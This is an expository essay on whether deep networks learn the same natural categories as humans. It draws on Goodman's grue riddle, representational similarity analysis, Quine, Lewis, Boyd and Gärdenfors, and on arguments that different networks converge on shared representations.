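# Whether deep networks learn the same natural categories as humans

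## Categories, similarity and how a network represents things

A deep network is a computer program with many layers of simple arithmetic units. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network does well at a task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Nobody writes a definition of "dog" into the program, but the network comes to respond to some inputs alike and to others differently. In that sense it sorts things into categories, as people do. Whether its categories match human ones matters to psychologists who use networks as models of human perception, and to engineers who want a network to handle new cases roughly as a person would. Philosophers were asking a version of this question long before deep networks existed.

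A network can perform well on a task without having learned the same natural categories as humans, because two ways of sorting can agree on every case so far and differ on the next one.

### Grue, for emeralds and for networks

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, gave this difficulty its best-known form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as *grue* if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. If gemologists have examined thousands of emeralds, all before *t* and all green, then every one of those stones is also grue. Each is therefore evidence both that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. Yet the two generalizations conflict, because the first emerald that anyone examines after *t* will be green if all emeralds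 are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue.

Goodman's definition of "grue" depends on when people examine a thing, so a green emerald on display in a museum today stays both green and grue permanently. Looser paraphrases, such as "green until 2030 and blue thereafter", wrongly suggest that the stone changes colour.

Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, with a date hidden in it, only because we start with "green" and "blue". He added a partner, *bleen*, which covers blue things examined before *t* and green things not examined before *t*. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define our "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", and for them "green" would be the word with the date in it. The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so neither grammar nor logic can determine which is right. Goodman called predicates like "green" *projectible*,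 meaning that their observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. He, W. V. Quine and David Lewis gave quite different accounts of what makes a predicate projectible.

A network's training data leave the same choice open. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, where the top-left pixel of every training photograph happens to be red. The network could learn to answer by the animal. It could also learn to answer by the animal when the pixel is red and give the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules get every training photograph right, and a network can encode the second nearly as easily as the first. Aaronson and colleagues grant that nobody seriously expects a working system to misclassify animals because of a yellow pixel, but the training data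 cannot explain why it wouldn't, so something about the learning procedure must favour the first rule.

Aaronson and colleagues propose choosing a sparse rule, meaning one that depends on few features of the input, from among those that fit. "Green" depends on one feature, whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire, while "grue" also depends on the time. They prove that, given enough training examples, any sufficiently sparse rule that fits them will very probably hold on new data too, provided the old and new data agree on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use, even if the data differ in every other way. But the result assumes a given list of features. If we recode the photographs so that "animal combined with pixel colour" is a single feature and "animal" takes two to express, sparsity selects the wrong rule. To avoid this, they assume that the world always reaches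 a learner through certain distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound, though Goodman would have asked what distinguishes them.

Networks do go wrong on less artificial versions of the choice. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made a training set of simple shapes on a black background in which each of three labels went with one colour, one shape, one size and one orientation. A network could score perfectly by using any one of these four cues. The experimenters then tested the networks on new combinations in which the cues pointed to different labels. Networks of three quite different designs, each trained from ten random starting points, answered almost entirely by colour. In two of the designs, accuracy on the other cues fell to one in three, the level expected from guessing. The third design also learned a little about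 size, shape and orientation. When the experimenters removed colour from the set of cues, the networks relied on size instead. The networks' accuracy on the combinations they had trained on revealed none of these preferences.

### From a picture to a table of distances

Researchers usually study how a network sorts things by looking at what happens inside it. When the network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them. That list is the network's *representation* (many authors say "embedding") of the photograph at that layer. One can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Inputs that the network handles alike tend to lie near each other in this space.

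"Near" needs a measure, and a common one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v* drawn as arrows from the origin:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, a toy network that represents each picture with two numbers might give a robin (4, 1), a sparrow (3, 1) and a hammer (1, 3). The similarity of robin and sparrow is then 13/√170, or 0.997, and the similarity of robin and hammer is 7/√170, or 0.54. Subtracting each from 1 gives distances of 0.003 and 0.46.

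Doing this for every pair of items in a set gives a square table that is symmetric about its diagonal, which is all zeros because each item is at no distance from itself. Categories appear in the table as clusters, which are groups of items that are close to each other and far from the rest. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) points out that the large and small distances carry different information. Large distances between faces and houses indicate that a system is sensitive to the difference between them, while small distances among faces indicate that it is insensitive to differences within the category, such as which way a face is turned. The table doesn't name the clusters, so the researcher labels each one after looking at the items in it.

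### Four kinds of training

Where the points end up depends heavily on what the network is trained to do. Most networks that researchers compare with people have had one of four kinds of training.

To train a network with labels, people first sort a large collection of photographs into classes, perhaps a thousand of them. The training procedure then adjusts the network until its best guess is the class people chose. This rewards the network for separating the classes, but not directly for representing spaniels as more similar to terriers than to teapots.

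Self-supervised learning uses no labels. A common version makes two altered views of a photograph by cropping or recolouring it, then trains the network to give both views nearly the same representation. People still have some influence on what the network learns, because they choose the photographs and the alterations. For example, a network trained to match red and green versions of the same picture will learn to ignore colour.

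Image-caption matching trains two networks together, one for pictures and one for text, to represent each picture close to its own caption and far from the captions of other pictures. It is a form of language supervision, and every noun in the captions adds a human category to the training data.

The basic training task for language models is predicting the next word. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that came next. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar representations. No one labels the text, but people wrote it, so if a language model represents "robin" and "sparrow" similarly, this may reflect how people write about birds more than the birds themselves.

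### Comparing two tables

The numbers in one network do not correspond one by one to the numbers in another, still less to anything a psychologist can measure in a person. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, faced the same problem in neuroscience, where nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which recorded neuron. Their method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), instead compares tables of the distances between items in each system. If both systems have processed the same items, the tables have the same rows and columns and can be correlated. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, note that researchers can therefore skip the separate experiment that matching the units would often require.

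A person's table can come from ratings of how alike two things are, or from tasks such as choosing the odd one out of three pictures. Comparing such tables is a way to measure representational alignment, which Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, define as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. They trace the idea of comparing relations among items, instead of the items themselves, to psychological work from 1970.

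The correlation is often Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the distances. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (2024), for example, uses it to compare tables of cosine similarity between words. With four items, two birds and two tools, there are only six pairs, so the correlation can be calculated by hand. Rank 1 marks the smallest distance.

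| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| robin, sparrow | 1 | 2 |
| hammer, saw | 2 | 1 |
| sparrow, saw | 3 | 3 |
| robin, saw | 4 | 4 |
| sparrow, hammer | 5 | 5 |
| robin, hammer | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and *n* is the number of pairs. Two pairs differ by one rank each, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The correlation is close to 1 even though the model reverses the table's only comparison between distances inside a group, which is whether the two birds are more alike than the two tools.

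Coarse structure means which broad groups items fall into, and fine structure means how they are ordered within a group. A model can score high from coarse structure alone. Suppose a second model only distinguishes birds from tools, so that its two within-group distances are equal and its four between-group distances are equal. It still scores 0.83 against the same person. Fine structure is harder to detect in larger sets. Ten groups of ten items give 4,950 distances, of which only 450 are within a group. If those are the 450 smallest for both the person and the model, randomly shuffling only their order lowers the correlation by less than 0.001 on average.

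Networks can also get the coarse structure wrong. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected separate human judgments of broad differences, subtle differences within a category and the boundaries between classes. In their tests, vision networks often missed the broad relations. One network trained on labels placed lizards near certain plants and fruits, apparently because of similar texture, colour or background. A single correlation over a mixed set of pictures would not separate such errors from the successes. Other scores, such as the mutual nearest-neighbour score and centered kernel alignment (CKA), weigh coarse and fine structure differently.

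RSA also compares how a network's points lie, which can be a poor guide to what the network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to output two features, one harder to learn than the other. They found that RSA can mislead when one feature takes up more of the representation, even though the network has learned to report both. Any comparison of tables is also limited to the items in them. Two networks that had learned the two cat-and-dog rules could have identical tables for every photograph with a red corner pixel, and so an RSA score of 1. Telling them apart would require a photograph with a yellow corner pixel.

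### Three things "natural" can mean

People who ask whether networks learn natural categories may have any of three questions in mind, and different observations bear on each.

A category is *natural for humans* if people readily form it, name it and generalize from it. Psychologists can test this by asking people what they call things, which things they find alike, and what they expect of a new item after seeing a few examples. The Big Dipper is clearly natural in this sense, but Goodman liked to use it as an example of a grouping that people made by picking out some stars and naming them, and that nothing about the stars themselves requires. A network trained on captioned photographs of the night sky might well learn the Big Dipper too, and it would then agree with people because of the captions.

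A category is *natural for the data* if the statistics of the training data favour it, whatever the learner. The test is to train different learners on the same data, then change the data and see whether the category disappears. Agreement among several networks is only limited evidence, because it may come from what the networks have in common. In the experiment of Scimeca and colleagues, all three network designs settled on colour, although colour predicted the labels no better than shape did. They attribute this to a general bias in deep networks towards cues with a short description. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise hold that what a network learns easily depends on the combination of its architecture, its training data, the quantity that training minimizes and the procedure that minimizes it.

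A category is *natural in the world* if it marks a real division among things, independently of any learner or dataset. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 differ in this way, since one is stable and the other decays, although nobody can see the difference in a lump of charcoal. Human agreement is therefore not necessary, and the Big Dipper, which people agree in seeing as a group, suggests that it is not sufficient either. Predictive success is not quite enough. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, discusses image features that help networks predict labels on new photographs although people cannot make them out. These features may be natural for the data without being natural for humans. It is much less clear whether they are also natural in the world because, as Buckner observes, an artefact such as a lens flare can also be useful for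 prediction. Better evidence would come from outside the original data. If a network grouped beetles by their photographs, and the groups also differed in their DNA, which was not used in training, that would be some reason to think the network had found a division among the beetles and not just among the pictures.

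## What makes a category natural: Goodman, Quine, Lewis and natural kinds

If natural categories group things that resemble each other, and resemblance depends on how many properties things share, then some properties must count more than others. In the 1960s Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved that if every possible property counts equally, every pair of things is equally alike. This is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by such a count, an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another.

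### The ugly duckling theorem

There are 2ⁿ possible classes of *n* objects, because each object can be either in a class or out of it. If belonging to each class counts as a property, then any two objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because each of the other *n* − 2 objects can be in or out of a class that contains both.

A robin, a sparrow and a hammer form eight possible classes, including the empty one. The robin and the sparrow share two of them, {robin, sparrow} and {robin, sparrow, hammer}. The robin and the hammer also share two, {robin, hammer} and the class of all three, and so do the sparrow and the hammer. Counting differences doesn't distinguish the pairs either, since for every pair exactly four of the eight classes contain one member and not the other.

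We can define {robin, hammer} from ordinary properties using "and", "or" and "not", so it's hard to dismiss it as not a real property. If "bird" is true of the robin and the sparrow, and "red-breasted" is true only of the robin, then "red-breasted or not a bird" is true of exactly the robin and the hammer. Excluding compound properties doesn't help much, because which properties look compound depends on the vocabulary we start with, as with Goodman's "green" and "grue".

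Weighting the properties does help. If the class {robin, sparrow} counts for 5 and every other class counts for 1, the robin and the sparrow score 6, while each of the other two pairs scores 2. Any system that treats some things as more alike than others must weight properties in this way. A trained network does, because some properties of a photograph change the network's representation a lot and others hardly change it. The theorem therefore allows for real similarity, but counting properties can't supply the weights.

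Philosophers disagree about where predicates are entrenched, or firmly established. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, distinguishes three views. Goodman placed entrenchment in language, Quine placed it in human cognition, and realists place it in the structure of the world.

### Goodman: the record of past use

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman answers his own riddle by appealing to how people have used predicates in the past. People project a predicate when they observe some cases and adopt a generalization about the rest. They have projected "green" many times and "grue" almost never. When two generalizations fit the evidence equally well and conflict, Goodman keeps the one whose predicates have the better record of projection, a record he calls entrenchment.

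Entrenchment belongs to the class of things that a predicate picks out, not to the word, so "green" and the French "vert" share one record of use in predictions. A nameless feature inside a network could therefore be well entrenched if it picks out the green things. A familiar word can also be poorly entrenched. Philosophers have written "grue" many times since 1954, but hardly anyone has used it to predict the colour of a stone.

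Goodman argued that a new predicate can inherit entrenchment from a related one, so a rule that favours old predicates still allows the new ones that science needs. The name of a newly discovered element has no history of its own, but it gains some entrenchment because chemists have long made successful generalizations about chemical elements.

The charge of relativism is harder to answer. As Hatef points out, Goodman's account makes whether an induction is proper depend on the language in which someone makes it. A community that had always projected "grue" would be as justified in doing so as we are in projecting "green". Goodman accepted something close to this, since he thought that a way of categorizing is right because it is entrenched, rather than entrenched because it is right. He could add that experience shapes languages, so predicates that led to bad predictions would tend to fall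 out of use. This reply works for many bad predicates, but it can't separate "green" from "grue", because the two have been equally accurate so far.

It is also unclear whose record of past projection should count for a network trained on human text. If the human record counts, a language model's categories would pass Goodman's test largely because the model inherited them from its training text, which people wrote in a vocabulary that generations of projection had already settled.

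The alternative is to judge entrenchment by the network's own training history. Each guess during training is a little like a projection, and training strengthens whatever features led to correct guesses. By that standard, colour was entrenched for the networks of Scimeca and colleagues, which had relied on it with complete success until the experimenters recombined the cues. But nearly any feature that survives training would then be entrenched, including one that depends on a corner pixel, so the standard would exclude little.

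The human record therefore seems the better choice. A network would pass if, after a few examples, it extended a new category in line with well-entrenched human predicates. Success would be more informative in a network trained without captions or labels, because it would have had fewer chances to copy human categories.

### Quine: a sense of similarity that science replaces

Quine took up the riddle in "Natural Kinds" (1969). He held that projectible predicates are those true of all and only the things of some kind, and that things of a kind are similar. We expect the next emerald to be green because green emeralds seem more alike to us than grue ones do. Without a sense of similarity, an infant could not learn a single word, because all stimuli would seem equally alike. Quine concluded that people are born with a spacing of qualities, which makes some stimuli closer together than others.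 This is a prior weighting in Watanabe's sense, and Quine credited natural selection with making it useful.

Quine did not think our innate sense of similarity was final. Khalidi (2013), in *Naturalizing Kinds*, quotes his remark that "Color is king in our innate quality space", which Quine followed by denying that colours would count as kinds from a cosmic point of view. Each science develops its own standard of similarity as it matures. Chemists compare things by their molecules, and biologists compare organisms by their ancestry or their genes. As Khalidi explains, one organism might count as more similar to a second than to a third if it shares more gene variants with the second. This count avoids the ugly duckling theorem because it includes only a restricted list of properties, in effect giving every other property a weight of zero. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution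 Quotes* (2012), Quine describes things that are similar in this later sense as "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science".

The appeal to evolution is incomplete, because selection could not have favoured creatures that expected green over creatures that expected grue. All our ancestors lived before Goodman's time *t*, when both kinds of creature would have picked the same fruit and left the same number of descendants. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, add the more general worry that poor reasoning can be highly adaptive. What helps an animal survive may be a bad guide to what the world is like. Their example is the contrast between our colour concepts and the physical spectrum of light.

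Quine replied by rejecting the demand for a justification that doesn't already rely on science. He thought we may use biology to explain why our inductions tend to succeed, without first solving the problem of induction. In a note that Hubálek (2025) discusses, he writes that natural selection dissolves "realism and idealism into each other", presumably because our standards of similarity are our own but the world helped shape them. This position is reasonable for someone who already trusts science, but it won't persuade anyone who wanted to know why "green" deserved that trust in the first place.

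Quine also expected that a mature science would no longer need the notion of a kind. Khalidi thinks this doesn't follow. Even if chemists can say exactly which molecules two samples share, the groups they form on that basis still support predictions and explanations, and so are still kinds. He uses "vertebrate" to show how science revises a category. Biologists introduced it for animals with a spinal column, came to see common descent as what mattered, and now include some animals that have no vertebrae.

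Quine's account gives two tests of whether a network's categories are natural, and they can conflict. The first is whether the network reproduces the similarities that people find obvious, which would make its categories natural for humans. The second is whether its distances follow the similarities recognized by a mature science, in which case it should sometimes disagree with untrained people. For instance, hippopotamuses are more closely related to whales than to pigs, but a network that learned from photographs and agreed perfectly with casual human judgments would probably place them closer to pigs. Its agreement with people would be evidence that it had not yet met the scientific standard.

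### Lewis: a short definition in the vocabulary of physics

David Lewis, an American metaphysician, wanted a standard of naturalness that did not depend on human language or psychology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains, he held that for any set of actual and possible objects there is a property of belonging to that set, so "grue" expresses a property just as "green" does. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis therefore singled out a small minority of properties that make the things sharing them resemble each other and that matter to those things' causal powers. He called the most basic of these *perfectly natural*.

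Mass and electric charge are the usual candidates for what Lewis called perfectly natural properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis gave physics a central role in identifying these properties, and we shouldn't expect a complete list until physicists have a final theory.

Other properties are natural to a lesser degree. In "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), Lewis ranked them by the chains of definition that connect them to the perfectly natural ones, where a longer chain means a less natural property. "Has negative charge" needs almost no definition. "Dog" needs a very long one, which would have to describe molecules, then cells and genes, and then either a kind of body or a line of descent, all in terms of things like mass, charge and distance. The definition of "kettle" may be even longer. Kettles can be copper, steel, glass or plastic, and they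 are grouped together largely because of what people do with them, so the definition would also have to describe people and their purposes. "Contains an even number of electrons" has a much shorter definition than "dog" or "kettle", so it ranks as more natural, even though zoologists and cooks would have no use for it.

This looks like a problem for the theory, since "dog" is surely a better category than most. Lewis answered that everyday classes such as cats and pencils are still moderately natural, because very unnatural classes would need far longer definitions. This is convincing in some cases, and the cat-and-dog rule that depends on a corner pixel is again an example. Its definition has to include "cat", "dog" and a clause about the pixel, so it must be longer than the definition of the ordinary rule. Lewis's theory would also supply a list of distinguished features that doesn't depend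 on the learner, which Aaronson and colleagues had to assume in their sparsity argument.

Most comparisons are less clear. Suppose a network relies on some fine pattern of light and dark that people never notice. A definition of that pattern in terms of light intensities at various points could easily be shorter than any definition of "dog", although nobody can work out either length. So we can't judge how natural a network's categories are, in Lewis's sense, by whether they match ours. Scholz and Vosgerau quote Lewis rejecting what he called a psychologistic theory of naturalness, on which some properties are more natural because our mental states happen to involve them. He would presumably also have rejected a theory based on a network's internal states.

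A further question is how anyone could know which properties are perfectly natural. Hatef observes that we can study what is entrenched in our language or minds, but have no such direct access to what is entrenched in the world. Philosophers usually defer to science on this question, but science relies on induction, which already needs projectible predicates.

Hatef tries to break this circle by distinguishing two ways a category can depend on people. Physicists had to form the concept of a quark, but quarks would exist and behave as they do without physicists. Money, however, would not exist without people who treat it as money. As evidence he points to atoms and genes, which began as theoretical posits and became observable as instruments improved. He concedes that the argument for realism about such kinds must not rest on induction, or it would be circular too. It isn't obvious that any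 argument from the success of science meets this condition.

Some philosophers doubt that we need perfectly natural properties. Lewis believed in them mainly because they were useful in so many of his theories, including those of laws and reference. Eddon and Meacham (2015), in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, argue that one can modify those theories to do without them.

If Lewis was right, a network would come closest to learning natural categories by learning something like electric charge from particle tracks in a detector, not by sorting photographs of pets, however well it did so.

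### Property clusters and degrees of projectibility

Many philosophers of science prefer a standard by which tigers count as a natural kind. The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, who in 1843 criticized the botanist Carl Linnaeus's classification of plants by their number of stamens and pistils. In Khalidi's account, Mill objected that plants with the same number of these parts have little else in common. Members of a natural group share a great many properties, so learning that something belongs to the group allows us to predict much more about it.

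The American philosopher Richard Boyd, who defended this approach in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), added an account of why the properties occur together. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, explains that Boyd saw a natural kind as a cluster of properties that certain mechanisms keep in a stable balance. In a biological species, these mechanisms include interbreeding, common descent, shared development and environmental pressure. No one property has to be present in every member, so a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger.

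The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that if a kind is only a loose cluster, people, not nature, decide what goes into it. Boyd replied that we should expect unclear cases when the mechanisms that hold a cluster together are imperfect. While one species is splitting into two, there may be no fact about where the line falls, and a sharper definition would misdescribe the animals. This seems right about species, but chemical elements and fundamental particles pose a different problem. They are about the best examples of natural kinds, yet critics whom Valero discusses point out that no balancing mechanism seems to hold their properties together.

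Later theorists therefore say less about causes. Matthew Slater requires only that the cluster be stable, and compares it to three friends who like to go to the mall together, so that seeing one is good evidence that the other two are around. Manolo Martínez changed the story to a love triangle, in which seeing one person is no evidence about the others, but seeing two together is good evidence that the third is absent. Valero reports that Martínez finds this structure in genetics, where the effect of one gene can depend on another. Networks can learn such combinations too, and a researcher who looked only for features that tend to occur together would miss them.

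Valero requires only projectibility, which he treats as a matter of degree. "Tiger" supports predictions about diet, anatomy, behaviour and ancestry, while "discovered on a Tuesday" supports almost none. "Jade" falls in between, because it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that are both hard enough for tools but differ in chemical composition. An obvious objection is that this view counts too many categories as natural, since even "things heavier than my head" supports a few predictions. Valero replies that such categories are natural only to a very small degree, and that theories that draw a sharp line have repeatedly excluded categories scientists need.

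Watanabe's theorem is also a problem for degrees of projectibility. Among *n* objects, any *k* of them belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ classes, so if we only count shared classes, ten tigers have no more in common than ten things picked at random. Degrees of projectibility make sense only if some predictions matter more than others. Khalidi asks for properties that do not simply follow from the group's definition and that are scientifically important, in that they explain things and lead to new predictions. He agrees with Mill that importance can vary from one science to another. Geologists sort fossils by period, for example, while zoologists sort them into families. On this view, no single ranking of groupings serves all purposes, but some groupings are still better than others for a given purpose.

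This standard is the easiest to test on a network. As with the beetles and their DNA, researchers can check whether membership in a group predicts anything outside the training data. A group can form a tight cluster without meeting the standard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "round and green things" as an example of an arbitrary class, which includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. A vision network could separate these from everything else without error, even though they have nothing in common beyond being round and green.

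The same entry describes a similar difficulty in psychology. If "intelligence" just means whatever an IQ test measures, nobody can ask whether the test measures it correctly. Similarly, a category defined as whatever one network groups together needs some further property that the network was not already using.

Boyd's version also requires the right sort of cause. If anglers like to pose with their catch, fish and human hands will often appear together in photographs. That cluster is stable and has a causal explanation, but the explanation lies in how anglers take photographs. A network that learned this cluster would have found a category that is natural for the data, and perhaps even a real kind of photograph, but not a kind of fish.

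### Gärdenfors: convex regions

The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric standard, which is attractive here because networks also represent things as points in a space. As Scholz and Vosgerau summarize it, a natural property must occupy a *convex* region, meaning that any point between two points in the region is also in it. If two shades are both green, so is every shade between them. Gärdenfors argued that "grue" fails this test when time is one of the dimensions.

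For example, suppose each stone has a hue *h*, negative for green and positive for blue, and a date of first examination *s*, negative before *t* and positive after it. A green stone at *h* = −1, *s* = −3 is grue, and so is a blue stone at *h* = 3, *s* = 1. The stone halfway between them, at *h* = 1, *s* = −1, is not grue, because it is blue and was first examined before *t*. But any stone between two green stones is also green, because its *h* is negative.

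But the result depends on the axes. If we replace *h* with a number *g* that equals −*h* before *t* and *h* afterwards, the grue stones are exactly those with positive *g*, which is a convex region, while the green stones occupy two separate regions. This is Goodman's symmetry in geometric form. Gärdenfors recognised that people might choose a space to suit their favourite properties. He argued that we cannot choose the space freely, because psychologists can derive it from people's judgments of similarity, and because human concepts have adapted through successful and unsuccessful dealings with the world.

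Scholz and Vosgerau think convexity is not enough to make a category natural. Orcs and wizards probably occupy convex regions just as many real animals do, so a convexity standard would count fictional kinds as natural. They conclude that convexity is a mark of concepts that a mind can use efficiently. This fits what it means for a category to be natural for humans, but it leaves open whether the category is natural in the world.

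A network can also pass a convexity test because of its design alone. Many classifiers score each class with a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's representation, plus a constant, and choose the class with the highest score. At the midpoint between two pictures' representations, each class's score is the average of its scores at the two ends. If "dog" scores highest at both ends, it also scores highest at the midpoint, and the same reasoning covers every other point on the line between them. Each class therefore occupies a convex region of the last layer, even if the labels were random and the network memorised them. Convexity is only worth testing where the network's design doesn't guarantee it, such as in an earlier layer or in a space that psychologists have built from human judgments.

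The table lists what would count as success by each standard.

| Standard | Where the weighting of properties comes from | What a network's category must do to pass | Is a match with everyday human categories enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment (Goodman) | The record of past projections | Extend to new cases as well-entrenched human predicates do | Largely, though the network may have copied them from text or labels |
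| Innate similarity (Quine) | Evolution | Group things that people find alike without instruction | Yes |
| Scientific similarity (Quine) | Mature sciences | Follow shared molecules, genes or ancestry, even where these conflict with appearances | No |
| Perfect naturalness (Lewis) | The basic properties of physics | Correspond to a basic physical property, or have a short definition in terms of such properties | No |
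| Property clusters (Boyd) | Causal mechanisms | Pick out properties that occur together because of a mechanism in the things themselves, not in how people photographed or described them | No |
| Graded projectibility | The predictions that matter to some inquiry | Support many reliable predictions about properties that the network did not use | No, but many everyday categories do well |
| Convexity (Gärdenfors) | A space built from similarity judgments | Occupy a convex region where the network's design does not guarantee one | Often, but fictional kinds would pass too |

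## Theoretical arguments that different learners should converge

The philosophers' standards do not explain why two networks should come to weight properties in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they should, and proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

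The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same events, so a network trained on photographs and another trained on text might both infer those events if each were good enough. Huh and colleagues report that more capable vision networks have representations more similar to one another's, and that more capable language models have representations more similar to those of vision networks. The hypothesis goes beyond these measurements by explaining why similarity should increase with capability. It also holds that what the networks share reflects the world, a claim one can reject while accepting the explanation.

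### Tasks, size and simplicity

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence, one of which is the number of tasks. A representation good enough for ten tasks is good enough for any five of them, so adding tasks can only rule representations out. For example, the networks of Scimeca and colleagues could not have relied on colour alone if they had also had to name shapes regardless of colour. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins had already given the name "contravariance principle" to the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions.

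The solutions in a smaller set are not necessarily similar to each other, because tasks constrain a network's answers but not the distances between its internal representations. The toy network described earlier represented a robin as (4, 1) and a hammer as (1, 3). Suppose we multiply the second number by ten in one layer and have the next layer divide it by ten. The network still gives the same answers, but the cosine similarity of robin and hammer rises from 0.54 to 0.94.

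Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, describe the original principle as informal and prove a precise version. They measure a task's difficulty by how many units in a layer must respond nonlinearly to solve it. A network is minimal, roughly, if no unit duplicates the work of others. If two minimal networks solve a hard task and their final layers match up to a linear transformation, then, except in vanishingly rare cases, their earlier layers also match, down to individual units.

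Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether training avoids the rare cases. Minimality is a strong assumption for a large network, which has room for many duplicate units. They also point out that duplicates can make two networks' tables of distances arbitrarily different even if the networks use the same features. If one network has a single unit for wings and another has fifty copies of it, wings count for far more in the second network's distances.

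The second proposed cause is network size. If there is one best representation for a given kind of training, two large networks can both learn it, while two small ones may be unable to and learn different substitutes instead. This argument requires that all the best representations have the same distances. The example of the robin and the hammer shows that equally good solutions can have different distances.

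Size could even make networks less alike, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Huh and colleagues answer that deep networks favour simple fits, and larger ones more strongly. This third cause is probably the most important, because it is the only one that favours some solutions over others that do equally well. The favoured solution need not be a good one, however, and the same bias may be why the networks of Scimeca and colleagues all came to rely on colour.

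*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves complete convergence in a very simple case, that of networks whose layers are all linear. Two such networks may differ in depth and width, and may see the same data after different reversible transformations. If both learn by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network after each small random batch of examples, every layer of one ends up with the same geometry as every layer of the other, apart from overall scale. Almost none of the solutions that fit the data equally well have this property. The random batches push the networks towards it by favouring solutions where the training signal fluctuates least.

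Ziyin and Chuang note that this mechanism is not one of the three that Huh and colleagues proposed. It is also easy to disrupt. *Weight decay*, a common penalty on large connection strengths, breaks the perfect match, although Huh and colleagues list it as a source of the simplicity bias that is supposed to produce convergence. Transforming the target answers also breaks the match, though transforming the inputs does not. Two networks given the same inputs but trained to produce answers on differently stretched scales will therefore learn different distances, a prediction that nobody had confirmed in practice when Ziyin and Chuang wrote. A linear network can't learn most of the categories of interest here, so the proof is better evidence that the training method matters than that real networks converge.

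### From co-occurrence to similarity

Huh and colleagues propose one possibility, among others, for what networks converge on, if they do converge. They derive it for an idealized world.

The world is a sequence of separate events. A learner sees only observations of them, such as photographs or sentences. Each event always produces the same observation, and no two events produce the same one.

Some observations tend to occur close together in time. Let P(*a*, *b*) be the probability that two observations from nearby moments are *a* and *b*, and let P(*a*) and P(*b*) be their overall probabilities. If *a* and *b* occurred independently, P(*a*, *b*) would equal P(*a*)P(*b*).

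The learner is *contrastive*, meaning that it learns to distinguish pairs of observations from nearby moments from pairs whose two observations were drawn independently. It represents each observation as a list of numbers, *f*(*a*) or *f*(*b*), and scores a pair by the dot product of the two lists. Training pushes this score towards the logarithm of the odds that the pair came from nearby moments.

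Bayes' rule gives the best possible score. If half of all training pairs are nearby ones, the odds for the pair (*a*, *b*) are P(*a*, *b*) to P(*a*)P(*b*). Any other proportion multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, which adds a constant *c* to the logarithm. A perfect learner therefore satisfies

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = ln [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))] + *c*

The logarithm on the right is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of *a* and *b*. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, zero if exactly as often, and negative if less often.

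For example, suppose dawn and the appearance of the morning star each have probability 0.2, and their joint probability is 0.1. If they were independent, their joint probability would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The ratio of 0.1 to 0.04 is 2.5, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Given equal numbers of nearby and random pairs, a perfect learner would assign a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 71%, to this pair being a nearby one.

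Because observations correspond one to one with events, a photograph of dawn and a photograph of the morning star occur together exactly as often as the events do, and so do the two matching sentences. A perfect learner trained on photographs and another trained on sentences will therefore have the same table of similarities, up to a constant, although their lists of numbers may be completely different.

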